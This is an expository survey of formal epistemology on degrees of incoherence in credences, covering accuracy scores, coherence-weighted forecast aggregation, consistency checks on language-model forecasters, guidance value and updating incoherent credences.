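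The tradeoff also weakens once the reasoner notices her incoherence. Thorstad is open to giving coherence some weight after a person has chosen her method, though he doubts that it should have complete priority. Suppose she has credence 0.8 in each of the three circular statements about cities, notices the circle, and lowers each credence to 2/3. Her Brier score falls from 0.72 to 0.67 if two of the statements are true, and from 1.32 to 1.00 if only one is. She has kept the better rule and gained accuracy by becoming coherent. Noticing the circle takes effort, so at this stage she is trading accuracy against effort.

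One critic, arguing from preferences, doubts that an incoherent agent has any reason by its own standards to become coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can get from almost any combination of apples and dollars to any other through trades it considers fair, so it seems implicitly to value them all equally. It therefore has no more reason to avoid losing money than to become even less coherent. Others reply that real people compare where they started with where they ended up, and stop trading when they notice that they have lost money and gained nothing.

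Something similar is true of credences. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, and calculates her expected Brier score one statement at a time. She expects a penalty of 0.24 on each, or 0.48 in total, and a total of 0.50 if she moves to (0.5, 0.5), so by this calculation she should stay where she is. But her actual penalty is 0.52 whether or not A is true, which is worse than the 0.50 she would get by moving. She can work this out without using her credences, by calculating the penalty in each possible world. So she has a reason to change, as long as she cares about her score and can tell which worlds are possible.

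### Are coherent people more accurate?

We can check someone's coherence before anyone knows whether their beliefs are true. If more coherent people are usually more accurate, we can use coherence to decide whose forecasts to trust.

Early studies by George Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues object in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that these studies had too few participants to detect one. They also point out that the studies measured accuracy by squared errors, which can't cancel out, but incoherence by average errors, which can. Later studies, including one on baseball predictions, did find correlations. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, the most accurate 2% of participants, known as superforecasters, also did better than others on tests of logical coherence.

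Several researchers have used coherence to combine forecasts. They ask each person for the probabilities of some logically related statements, find the nearest coherent probabilities by squared distance, and then take an average that gives more weight to people whose original answers were closer to coherent. Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor used this method on sports and economic forecasts in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008). *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), by Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy, adjusted and weighted forecasts in two studies and reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

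In one of their data sets, for example, 58 psychology students judged the probability of four statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Someone who has no idea might answer 50% to everything. This is coherent for the first two statements, but 50% for Armstrong and 50% for Aldrin imply 100% for "either Armstrong or Aldrin". The last two statements therefore identify people who use 50% to mean "I don't know".

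Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data, first replacing everyone's answers with the nearest coherent ones so that any further gain would come from the weighting alone. In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with a simple average. This figure comes from simulated groups of 100, drawn repeatedly from at most 30 real students in each experiment, so it is uncertain how well it would hold for a new group.

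When Collins and colleagues weighted people by their coherence on the question at hand, the average error fell considerably, but it fell much less when they used people's coherence on the other 59 questions, and hardly at all for students who had judged the four statements about each topic one after another. The method also worked better when the related statements were far apart.

Collins and colleagues explain this by treating coherence as a sign that a person knows the answer to a particular question, which doesn't reveal much about how well they will do on others. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer all four questions correctly, and correct answers are always coherent. Someone who is guessing has to remember earlier answers to stay coherent, which is harder when the questions are far apart. But a person who is certain of the wrong answer is also coherent.

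In other tasks, coherence leads directly to accuracy. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people read about two species of turtle on a fictional island and the genes they carry. Participants received some of the relevant probabilities and estimated the rest, which follow by Bayes' theorem, so anyone whose estimates followed the theorem got the right answer. Weighting by coherence usually helped here too, although very strong weighting made the results worse, and in one condition groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25.

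Experiments on intelligence analysts come closer to testing what happens when people try to reason better. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts a set of problems before and after brief instruction, and their judgments became more coherent. The instruction was about Bayesian problems, so the result may not extend to questions where the analysts lack the relevant facts.

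*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence organizations recommend. It compared analysts who had recently learned the method and used it with analysts from the same cohort who hadn't been trained in it. The trained analysts' judgments were less coherent and marginally less accurate, but the experiment changed their whole approach to the task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of coherence on accuracy.

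### Consistency checks on language models

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, which makes it easier to test whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated groups of logically related questions about future events and asked forecasters based on eight models for probabilities. They applied ten checks to the answers, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 groups of questions.

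One of their measures of incoherence is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee by trading against the forecasts in a market with logarithmic payoffs. For an event and its negation, with credences $a$ and $b$, it is

$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Big)$$

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, this gives about 0.041, the same as the degree of incoherence under the logarithmic score. The two are equal whenever the questions are unconditional. Moving to the nearest coherent credences improves the logarithmic score by at least the degree of incoherence in every world. No alternative can guarantee a larger improvement, because the expected improvement from any alternative, calculated using the nearest coherent credences, is at most the degree of incoherence. The profit a bettor can make from these forecasts therefore equals the accuracy that the forecaster can be sure to gain by becoming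 coherent.

Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 from the model's forecasts, roughly the profit available from credences of 0.5 in an event and 0.6 in its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles. Later models may do better.

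They then compared each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score on questions whose answers were known by the time of the study. The table shows some of the correlations. A positive number means that more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Correlation with the Brier score | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" against A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
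| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" against A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The correlations vary greatly from one check to another, and the negation check changes sign between the two data sets. The number of forecasters was small, so some of this variation may be due to chance. As Paleka and colleagues point out, better models may simply be better at both tasks. The last row supports this explanation, since a model's errors on a standard exam predicted its forecasting accuracy almost as well as all ten checks together. (With their other measure of incoherence, the correlations for all ten checks were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

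Correlations like these don't show that repairing incoherence makes a forecaster more accurate. A well-informed forecaster will usually be both accurate and coherent, but a poorly informed one who makes her probabilities add up correctly is still poorly informed. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, including negation, without knowing anything about the events.

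Paleka and colleagues tested a method for repairing incoherent forecasts, using a forecaster based on GPT-4o mini. For each question, the forecaster generated related questions, asked the model for probabilities, and replaced the original answer with the one from the nearest coherent set of probabilities. They repeated the process up to four times. The forecaster became more coherent on the checks used for the repairs, but it did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

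This is consistent with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees an improvement in every world only for the total score on a group of related questions. The repaired forecaster answered only one of them. Suppose its credences in A and not-A are both 0.6, and it changes them to 0.5. If A is true, its penalty on A rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and its penalty on not-A falls from 0.36 to 0.25. The total falls by 0.02, but the score on A alone gets worse. If 60% of the statements treated this way are true, the average penalty on them rises from 0.24 to 0.25. The guaranteed gain is also small compared with the errors that come from not knowing the answer. In this example, becoming coherent improves the total score by 0.02, while learning whether A is true would improve it by 0.52.

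## Whether less incoherent credences are better in general

A reasoner who moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences becomes less incoherent and more accurate in every possible world. But this result applies only to credences on that line. Two people's credences will rarely lie on the same such line, and when they don't, the result gives us no reason to think that the less incoherent person's credences are better.

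Suppose someone is about to toss a coin, and H is the statement that it will land heads. An underconfident reasoner has credence 0.2 in both H and not-H. A confident reasoner has credence 0.9 in H and 0.15 in not-H.

| | Underconfident (0.2, 0.2) | Confident (0.9, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from coherence | 0.18 | 0.00125 |
| Brier score if the coin lands heads | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Brier score if the coin lands tails | 0.68 | 1.53 |

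The confident reasoner is much less incoherent, but if the coin lands tails, her Brier score is more than twice as bad.

Such cases are common. Suppose we pick two credences at random between 0 and 1, one for H and one for not-H. If we measure incoherence and inaccuracy by squared distance, the pair has an 84% chance of being less incoherent than the underconfident reasoner's credences, but only about a 13.5% chance of being more accurate than hers in both worlds.

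When the degree of incoherence is derived from the inaccuracy measure, less incoherent credences can't be less accurate in every world, but they may still be less accurate in the actual one.

In *An accuracy characterisation of approximate coherence*, Molinari (2024) thinks that De Bona and Staffel's result leaves Zynda's comparison with the machinist incomplete. A customer who orders a cylindrical part expects rounder parts to work better in general. Showing that every imperfect part can be made rounder in some way that also makes it more useful would be a weak defence of the specification. Likewise, we often judge that one person's credences are closer to coherence than another's and therefore better, even if neither person could reach the other's credences by moving straight towards coherence.

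Finding more paths on which accuracy improves in every world can't fill this gap, because under any reasonable inaccuracy measure there are pairs of credence functions, like the two in the table, where the less incoherent one is less accurate in some world. If the less incoherent function is better, it must be better in some sense other than being more accurate in every world.

### The largest guaranteed gain

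Molinari's proposal is to look at how much accuracy an incoherent reasoner passes up. For any alternative credences $f$, find the world in which switching to $f$ improves her score least. The improvement in that world is the gain that $f$ guarantees. Let $A(c)$ be the largest gain that any alternative to her credences $c$ guarantees:

$$A(c) = \max_f \, \min_w \, \big[S(c,w) - S(f,w)\big]$$

Molinari proves that $A(c)$ equals the degree of incoherence $I(c)$ for every additive, continuous and strictly proper measure with bounded penalties. The inequality behind the dominance theorem gives half of the proof by showing that the nearest coherent credences $c^*$ score better than $c$ by at least $I(c)$ in every world.

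The other half is the argument already given for the logarithmic score. No alternative $f$ can guarantee more than the expected gain from switching to it, and if we use $c^*$ to calculate the expectation, this gain is

$$E_{c^*}(c) - E_{c^*}(f) \;=\; I(c) - d(c^*, f) \;\le\; I(c)$$

The divergence $d(c^*, f)$ is zero only if $f = c^*$, so the nearest coherent credences are the only alternative that guarantees the full amount.

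In the example, the underconfident reasoner would lower her Brier score by 0.18 by moving to (0.5, 0.5), and the confident reasoner would lower hers by 0.00125 by moving to her nearest coherent credences, (0.875, 0.125). Both improvements hold whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it lands tails, the confident reasoner's Brier score is 1.5325. She could have avoided 0.00125 of that without knowing anything about the coin, and the remaining 1.53125 comes from expecting heads.

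Unlike the straight-line result, this one doesn't require a convex measure, so it also covers the spherical score.

The result also puts a lower limit on inaccuracy. Penalties are never negative, so a reasoner who misses a guaranteed gain of 0.18 must score at least 0.18 in every world. The result sets no upper limit, since someone with credence 1 in heads and 0 in tails misses no guaranteed gain but still scores 2 if the coin lands tails. Researchers have recently looked for similar limits on calibration error. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), earlier work on measuring incoherence provided none that hold in general.

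Since $A(c)$ and $I(c)$ are equal, ranking credence functions by incoherence is the same as ranking them by the guaranteed gain in accuracy they miss. Whether less incoherence is better in general then depends on one principle, which Molinari calls Graded Accuracy Dominance. According to this principle, if two people have credences in the same statements, the one who misses the smaller guaranteed gain is in some sense epistemically better off.

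An accuracy-firster who accepts the principle must accept that less incoherent credences are always in some sense better. One who rejects it must think that, for some pair of credence functions, the less incoherent one is in no sense better, even though it misses less guaranteed accuracy.

### Whether missing less is better

Molinari doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument for or against the principle. He supports it with a choice between four options whose payoffs depend on which of two worlds is actual. Two of the options are mistakes. One pays at least 90 units less than an available alternative in both worlds, and the other pays at least 1 unit less than its alternative in both worlds. These payoffs fit his description:

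| Option | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 10 |
| K+ | 100 | 100 |
| L | 99 | 0 |
| L+ | 100 | 1 |

Choosing K+ instead of K would yield 90 more units of utility in either world, while choosing L+ instead of L would yield 1 more. L isn't always better than K, since it yields less utility in world 2. Molinari still finds it natural to call the person who chooses K the worse decision-maker, because giving up guaranteed utility is a fault and that person gives up more of it.

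This seems right if the two people know only what is in the table. But suppose they also know that world 2 has a probability of 0.95. The expected payoff is then 10 for K and only 4.95 for L. K+ is still the best option, and on average K falls short of it by 90 and L by about 95. The person who chooses K gives up more guaranteed utility, but K is a better choice than L.

The same can happen with credences. If the chance of heads is 0.2, the confident reasoner's expected Brier score is about 1.23 and the underconfident reasoner's is 0.68. The confident reasoner misses out on much less guaranteed accuracy, but someone who knew the chance would rather have the underconfident reasoner's credences. Graded Accuracy Dominance can be true in both examples only because it requires the less incoherent person to be better "in some sense".

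The example with four options also assumes that the person choosing can work out every payoff in advance, which is reasonable for a coin toss but much less so for mathematics. Someone with credence 0.1 in each value of a remote digit of π misses a guaranteed gain of 0.90, while someone who makes a lucky guess and is certain of it misses nothing. But we would hardly call a person a bad decision-maker for overlooking an option she could find only after weeks of computing. The principle is therefore more plausible for judging credences than for judging the people who have them, although Molinari states it in terms of people.

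### A coin with a known bias

The nearest coherent credences guarantee the largest gain in accuracy, but they may be the wrong ones to adopt. Konek illustrates this with an example that Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson published in 2012 as an objection to Joyce's accuracy argument. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads and has no other relevant evidence. Like the underconfident reasoner, he has credence 0.2 in both H and not-H.

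His credence in H is the one his evidence supports, but his credence in not-H should be 0.8. Correcting that mistake alone won't give him credences that dominate his present ones in accuracy. If he keeps 0.2 for H, raising his credence in not-H makes him less accurate if the coin lands heads, and lowering it makes him less accurate if the coin lands tails. So every credence function that dominates his assigns H a credence that conflicts with the known chance.

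The table compares the two directions he could move in. The expected scores are based on the known chance, and the last column gives the rate of sure loss relative to the sum of the stakes.

| Credences in H and not-H | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Expected Brier score | Rate of sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now: (0.2, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Halfway to nearest coherent: (0.35, 0.35) | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.15 |
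| Nearest coherent: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Halfway to the chances: (0.2, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| The chances: (0.2, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 |

Moving towards (0.5, 0.5) improves his score however the coin lands. Moving towards (0.2, 0.8) worsens his score if the coin lands heads, but improves his expected score at every stage. The expected improvement holds for every strictly proper measure, because each of his credences ends up at least as close to the corresponding chance.

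Joyce replied in 2013 that an alternative can be better than a person's current one without being the one to choose. If I say that Churchill, Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok, Antarctica, in every season, I'm not recommending Churchill. Joshua should think harder about his total evidence and look for the best credences, which "might well not be found among the dominating credences". Once he does, he will see that the best ones are (0.2, 0.8).

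This is a good defence of probabilism, because Joshua's credences are still defective and coherent ones are still best. It helps less if the degree of incoherence is meant to show how much Joshua should care about it. His degree, 0.18, is the gain from adopting (0.5, 0.5), which he has good reason not to adopt.

The figure does give him a lower bound on what he can expect to gain by adopting the coherent credences that his evidence supports, whatever the evidence is. The degree of incoherence is the smallest divergence from any coherent function, so it can't be larger than the divergence from those credences, which is the expected gain from adopting them, calculated by their own lights. In his case the gain is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, twice his degree of incoherence. A reasoner who doesn't yet know what her evidence supports can therefore treat her degree of incoherence as the least she can expect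 to gain by working it out.

The example also shows that a slightly incoherent person can have better credences than a coherent one. Konek considers credences of 0.2 in H and 0.794 in not-H. A bettor can make a Dutch book against these credences but not against (0.5, 0.5). Still, the incoherent credences have an expected Brier score of about 0.32, compared with 0.50 for (0.5, 0.5).

### Choices that get worse

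Konek's main target is Staffel's use of Dutch books to show that less incoherent credences are better for guiding action. He gives Joshua a choice between two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

F pays 4 more than G if the coin lands heads, and G pays 2 more than F if it lands tails, so F is the better choice only for someone whose credence in H is above 1/3. Joshua's credence is 0.2, so he chooses G. Given the known chance of H, G has an expected payoff of 4.6 and F has one of 3.8, so he has chosen well.

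Now he moves towards (0.5, 0.5). When he is 44% of the way there, his credence in H passes 1/3 and he switches to F, which makes his choice worse by 0.8. Yet his rate of sure loss has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.17 by then, and it goes on falling to zero.

Because Joshua is incoherent, the option he prefers depends on which credence he uses. If he uses his credence of 0.2 in not-H, he already chooses F. Konek allows for this by adding up the expected payoffs of the choices that the two credences recommend. The total is 3.8 + 4.6 = 8.4 for Joshua's present credences, 7.6 for (0.5, 0.5) and 9.2 for (0.2, 0.8). Moving to the nearest coherent credences, (0.5, 0.5), lowers the total because it worsens the choice he makes with his credence in H and doesn't raise his credence in not-H enough to correct the choice he makes with that one.

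The same reasoning applies to any choice between two options whose payoffs depend on the coin. In each such choice, a threshold separates the credences in H that favour one option from those that favour the other, and Joshua chooses well if his credence is on the same side as the chance. Only a credence of 0.2 is on the right side of every threshold. If he moves towards (0.2, 0.8), neither credence crosses a threshold in the wrong direction.

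Konek concludes that immunity to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and a superforecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so immune to Dutch books, but the superforecaster will make much better decisions. Being open to a Dutch book is a reliable sign that some other credences would guide action better, but the size of the sure loss doesn't show how much better.

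*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) argues that making a statistical model's predictions coherent "removes inconsistency rather than inaccuracy", so we still have to test models on new data to find out which one leads to better decisions.

Staffel answered both critics in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek* (2022). Her book suggests moving directly to the nearest coherent credences, but it already excluded people like Joshua, who know that one credence needs more revision than another. The example is therefore consistent with her advice, but it is a difficulty for her claim that smaller sure losses make credences a better guide to action.

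### Guidance value

Konek thinks that Staffel's strategy works if we replace Dutch books with a better measure of practical value, guidance value. A credence's guidance value is how good its recommendations are on average across many decisions.

Consider a ticket that pays one dollar if a statement X is true. Someone offers it to the reasoner at a price of $t$ dollars, and she buys it if her credence $x$ in X is above $t$. If X is true, she chooses badly whenever the price is above $x$, because she turns down a profit of $1-t$. If X is false, she chooses badly whenever the price is below $x$, because she pays $t$ for a worthless ticket. Let $m(t)$ be the weight we give to offers at price $t$. Her average losses are

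$$g_1(x) = \int_x^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt \quad\text{if X is true}, \qquad g_0(x) = \int_0^x t\,m(t)\,dt \quad\text{if X is false}$$

Other choices between two options have the same structure. For example, Joshua's choice of F over G is equivalent to buying six tickets on heads at a third of a dollar each.

If we give every price a weight of 2, the two losses are $(1-x)^2$ and $x^2$, the Brier penalties. If the weight is $1/(t(1-t))$, which emphasizes prices near 0 and 1, they are $-\log x$ and $-\log(1-x)$, the logarithmic penalties. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that we can write every continuous, strictly proper score in this way. Such a score therefore measures both how far credences are from the truth and how much a person loses by acting on them, for some mix of decisions.

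The dominance theorem applies to guidance value, so some coherent credences would always lead an incoherent reasoner to better choices on average, whatever the truth is. Pettigrew uses this as a practical argument for probabilism that doesn't depend on Dutch books. Molinari's result also applies, so the reasoner's degree of incoherence measures the guaranteed average improvement in her choices that she misses by being incoherent.

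Suppose someone offers Joshua a ticket on heads and another on tails, each at a random price between 0 and 100 cents. On average, he does 34 cents worse than someone who knows how the coin will land, while a person with credences (0.5, 0.5) does 25 cents worse. The 9-cent difference is half of Joshua's degree of incoherence, because the Brier score gives each price a weight of 2.

Judged by the known chance, moving to (0.5, 0.5) makes Joshua's choices about the ticket on heads worse by 4.5 cents on average and his choices about the ticket on tails better by 13.5 cents, a net improvement of 9 cents. The move does harm in the choice between F and G, which Konek's objection relies on, but over all the prices it does more good than harm. Moving to (0.2, 0.8) would bring an average net improvement of 18 cents.

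### One step towards two goals

Accuracy and guidance value may call for different scores. For example, someone might measure accuracy by the Brier score but mostly make decisions at long odds, so the logarithmic score better measures the guidance value of her credences. Konek asks whether she can still become less incoherent in a way that is sure to improve both.

Suppose her credences in X and not-X are $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.2$, and she lowers both a little. Lowering her credence in X does harm if X is true, and lowering her credence in not-X does harm if X is false. To improve in both worlds, she therefore has to keep the two reductions in proportion. If she lowers $x$ by $r$ times as much as $y$, a score with weights $m$ improves in both worlds if

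$$\frac{1-y}{x}\cdot\frac{m(y)}{m(x)} \;<\; r \;<\; \frac{y}{1-x}\cdot\frac{m(y)}{m(x)}$$

The range depends on the score:

| Score | Smallest $r$ | Largest $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Brier | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Spherical | 1.18 | 2.65 |

If she lowers both credences by the same amount, her Brier and logarithmic scores improve in both worlds. If she lowers $x$ by one and a half times as much as $y$, her Brier and spherical scores improve in both worlds. No small step improves both the logarithmic and the spherical score in both worlds, because the ratios of the change in $x$ to the change in $y$ that work for one score don't work for the other.

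(The table also explains why the straight line to the nearest coherent credences can fail under the spherical score. From this starting point, the line has an $r$ of about 1.15, just below the smallest value that improves the score in both worlds.)

Konek therefore adds a premise called the Similarity Postulate. It requires the measures of a single person's accuracy and guidance value to be similar enough that the two ranges always overlap. Given this premise, an incoherent reasoner can always move slightly towards some coherent credences and be sure to improve both accuracy and guidance value. The argument works even if we measure accuracy by the spherical score, provided we measure guidance value by the Brier score.

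Konek doesn't defend the postulate properly, and it's hard to see how he could. He considers three sources for the weights in guidance value: how likely each kind of decision is by objective chance, how likely the reasoner thinks it is, and how much she cares about getting it right. He rejects the last as wishful thinking, since how much she cares about a decision has no bearing on whether she will face it. The other two depend on her circumstances. When she goes from an insurance office to a casino, the decisions she faces change, but the way her accuracy is measured presumably should not, so the two scores could be similar enough in one place but not in the other.

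Another limitation is that Konek has proved the result only for a statement and its negation. He also considers only choices between two options that depend on a single statement. To evaluate an option with several possible outcomes, a reasoner needs an expected payoff, and incoherent credences don't determine one.

The simplest way to satisfy the postulate is to use the same score for both purposes, but anyone who does this has to explain why the decisions a person happens to face should determine how we measure her accuracy, or the other way round.

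### The problem of the second best

A more general worry applies to any argument that recommends something because it is closer to an ideal. Economists have long known, under the name "the theory of the second best", that when one condition of an ideal can't be met, coming closer to meeting the others may make things worse. Philosophers use this theory to criticize such arguments. For example, someone who wants red wine but can't have it will probably prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine.

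Hammerton and Patra (2024), in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, try to classify systematically the ways in which reasoning about approximating an ideal goes wrong. The underlying problem is that two things can have similar features without being similar in value. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, applies the theory of the second best to ideals of rational belief.

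Coherence is vulnerable to the worry because it consists of many conditions, and fixing a violation of one can make a reasoner more incoherent overall. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in each of four statements: A, not-A, "A and B", and "A and C". Her credences in A and not-A add up to 1.2, so she lowers her credence in A to 0.4. Those two credences are now coherent together, but she is more confident in "A and B" and in "A and C" than in A. Her squared distance from coherence has gone up from 0.03 to 0.04, and the sum of the absolute differences from 0.2 to 0.4.

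A measure of the distance from full coherence avoids this mistake, since it takes all the conditions into account. She would have reduced both distances by lowering her credence in not-A to 0.4 instead. But less distance may still not mean more value. Molinari's result removes this worry for one kind of value, because the degree of incoherence is an amount of guaranteed accuracy, which accuracy-firsters care about. It leaves open whether a less incoherent reasoner does better in other respects, including how accurate she actually is.

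Thorstad's tradeoff is similar, since a more coherent method of forming opinions can be less accurate. The conflict can also arise between credences, because an ideal reasoner's credences are supported by the evidence as well as coherent. Joshua can become fully coherent by raising just one of his credences, in H or in not-H, from 0.2 to 0.8. Given the known chance, raising his credence in not-H lowers his expected Brier score from 0.68 to 0.32, while raising his credence in H increases it to 1.04.

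## How incoherent credences should change with new evidence

The degree of incoherence describes credences at one moment, but people revise their credences as they learn. The standard rule for coherent reasoners is conditionalization. If a reasoner learns that B is true and nothing else, her new credence in A should equal her earlier credence in "A and B" divided by her earlier credence in B. This ratio is her earlier credence in A given B.

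### Rules that agree only for coherent reasoners

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. She is incoherent, because the first two should add up to her credence in B. When she learns that B is true, there are at least three ways to work out her new credence in A:

- Divide 0.4 by her credence in B, which gives 0.444.
- Divide 0.4 by the sum of the first two credences, which gives 0.5.
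- Work out her credence in not-A as 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 and give A the remainder, 0.556.

For a coherent reasoner, all three give the same answer. The proof that they agree uses the additivity rule, which the incoherent reasoner has broken, so the proof doesn't help her choose among them.

The choice also affects how incoherent she is afterwards. If she divides both credences by 0.9, her new credences in A and not-A add up to 0.889. If she divides them by their own sum, they add up to exactly 1, however incoherent she was before. Suppose one person has credence 0.99 in each of three alternatives and another has 0.34 in each. If both learn that the third alternative is false and divide by the total, both end up with 0.5 in each of the other two, although the first person was much more incoherent to begin with.

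### One toss of a coin

Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that comparisons of incoherence are too sensitive to luck. If a careful forecaster in Seattle has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain on a November day and the day stays dry, we don't judge her less rational for it. Babic turns this idea into a requirement called comparative consistency. If one person's credences about some quantity are less incoherent than another's, and both update on the same observation, the first person's new credences should not be more incoherent than the second's, whatever they observe.

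His example concerns a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing tails. Since θ can be any number from 0 to 1, a reasoner's credences about it form a curve, and the area under the curve between two values is her credence that θ lies between them. A coherent curve has a total area of 1. The two reasoners have the curves

$$\frac{1}{1-\theta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

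The first curve is lopsided, rising without limit as θ approaches 1, and the area under it is infinite. The second is symmetrical, with high values at both ends, and the area under it is π, about 3.14. For curves like these, the total difference from the nearest coherent curve is the gap between the area and 1.

Bayes' rule has two steps. The reasoner first multiplies her curve by the probability of what she observed, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. She then divides the result by the area under it, so that the new area is 1. Babic leaves out the second step.

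| | Area, lopsided reasoner | Area, symmetrical reasoner | Less incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 | symmetrical |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 | symmetrical |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 | lopsided |

If the coin lands heads, the factor 1 − θ exactly cancels the lopsided curve, leaving a flat line with an area of 1. The reasoner who was infinitely incoherent is now perfectly coherent, and more coherent than the other, purely because of how the coin landed. Babic illustrates this with the divergence behind the logarithmic score, but says the argument doesn't depend on that choice.

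He has two reasons for not dividing by the area. Dividing would erase the feature that degrees of incoherence are meant to measure, and it would not change what the reasoner infers about the coin, because the ratio between her credences in any two ranges of values stays the same. He also argues that Bayes' rule, with or without the division, is the only plausible candidate. A reasonable update should satisfy the martingale principle, which requires a reasoner's present credence about a toss to equal the average of the credences she expects to have after learning more. Simon Huttegger showed that, under some modest assumptions, only updates proportional to those of Bayes' rule satisfy this principle in cases like this one.

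### Babic's replies

One might object that incoherent reasoners should repair their credences before they update. Babic replies that the lopsided reasoner can't, because dividing an infinite area by a finite number can't give 1. Nor can we simply ban such curves, since statisticians often use them when they want to assume as little as possible. He adds that a ban would depend on how we describe the problem, because a flat curve over the log odds becomes a curve with infinite area over θ. This last point is mistaken, because changing the description preserves the total area, and the flat curve already has infinite area over the log odds, which run from minus infinity to plus infinity.

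Another objection is that De Bona and Staffel assess credences at one time and make no claims about later ones. He replies that a reasoner's present credences already commit her to certain credences if the coin lands heads and to others if it lands tails. The complaint is therefore about two sets of commitments she has now, and he thinks an assessment should treat them alike.

He also considers what happens if we do divide by the area. Every reasoner whose area is finite then becomes coherent at the first update, however incoherent she was before. He concludes that what matters in updating is whether the new credences can be scaled to 1 at all, which is a yes-or-no question.

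### The measure, the rule or the ranking

The example also works without infinite areas or curves. Suppose the coin's chance of landing tails is either 20% or 80%, and three reasoners update without dividing. The table gives the sum of the differences between each reasoner's credences and the nearest coherent ones.

| Credences in "20%" and "80%" | Before | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
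| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two reasoners change places if the coin lands heads, as in Babic's example. The third reasoner starts out coherent but ends up more incoherent than one of the others however the coin lands. Without the division, her credences add up to 0.5, the probability she gave to that outcome before she saw the toss. The rule therefore makes a coherent reasoner incoherent whenever she learns something she wasn't already certain of.

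Babic anticipates this and says that people who care only about full coherence lose nothing by dividing by the total, while those who measure degrees of incoherence do. But anyone who measures degrees also assigns a coherent reasoner a degree of zero, and has no reason to accept a rule that makes her credences incoherent. So the example counts mainly against updating without dividing.

The size of the area probably doesn't mean anything either. Statisticians who use the symmetrical curve usually leave out the constant 1/π because it cancels later, and they would draw the same conclusions from a curve ten times as high. But a rate of sure loss treats credences as prices, so a reasoner who really had the symmetrical curve as her credences would pay $3.14 for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin has any chance of landing tails. Babic admits that it isn't clear how to interpret incoherent credences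 like these.

His claim about longer sequences also depends on the measure. He says that the reversal will happen after any number of tosses if they all land heads. By the sum of the differences, it lasts for only one toss. After two heads, the areas are 0.5 for the lopsided reasoner and 1.18 for the symmetrical one, so the symmetrical one is again less incoherent. (A single head among any number of tails does still reverse the ranking.)

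Comparative consistency itself seems too strong. Suppose two reasoners have credence 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow, and each has conditional credences about whether a match will go ahead. Given rain, the first has credence 0.6 that it will and 0.6 that it won't, but its credences given dry weather are coherent. The second has credence 0.55 in each outcome, both given rain and given dry weather. If we weight each error by the probability of its condition, as Potyka's measure does, the first reasoner's degree of incoherence is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the second's is 0.10. Now suppose it rains and both adopt their conditional credences. The first reasoner's degree of incoherence rises to 0.20 while the second's stays at 0.10, so the first is now more incoherent.

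This reversal depends on luck, but it doesn't seem unfair. The first reasoner's opinions about wet days were worse before it rained, and the rain made them the relevant ones. The same goes for the lopsided reasoner. Her curve treats heads and tails very differently, so there is no reason to assess her two sets of commitments as if they were alike.

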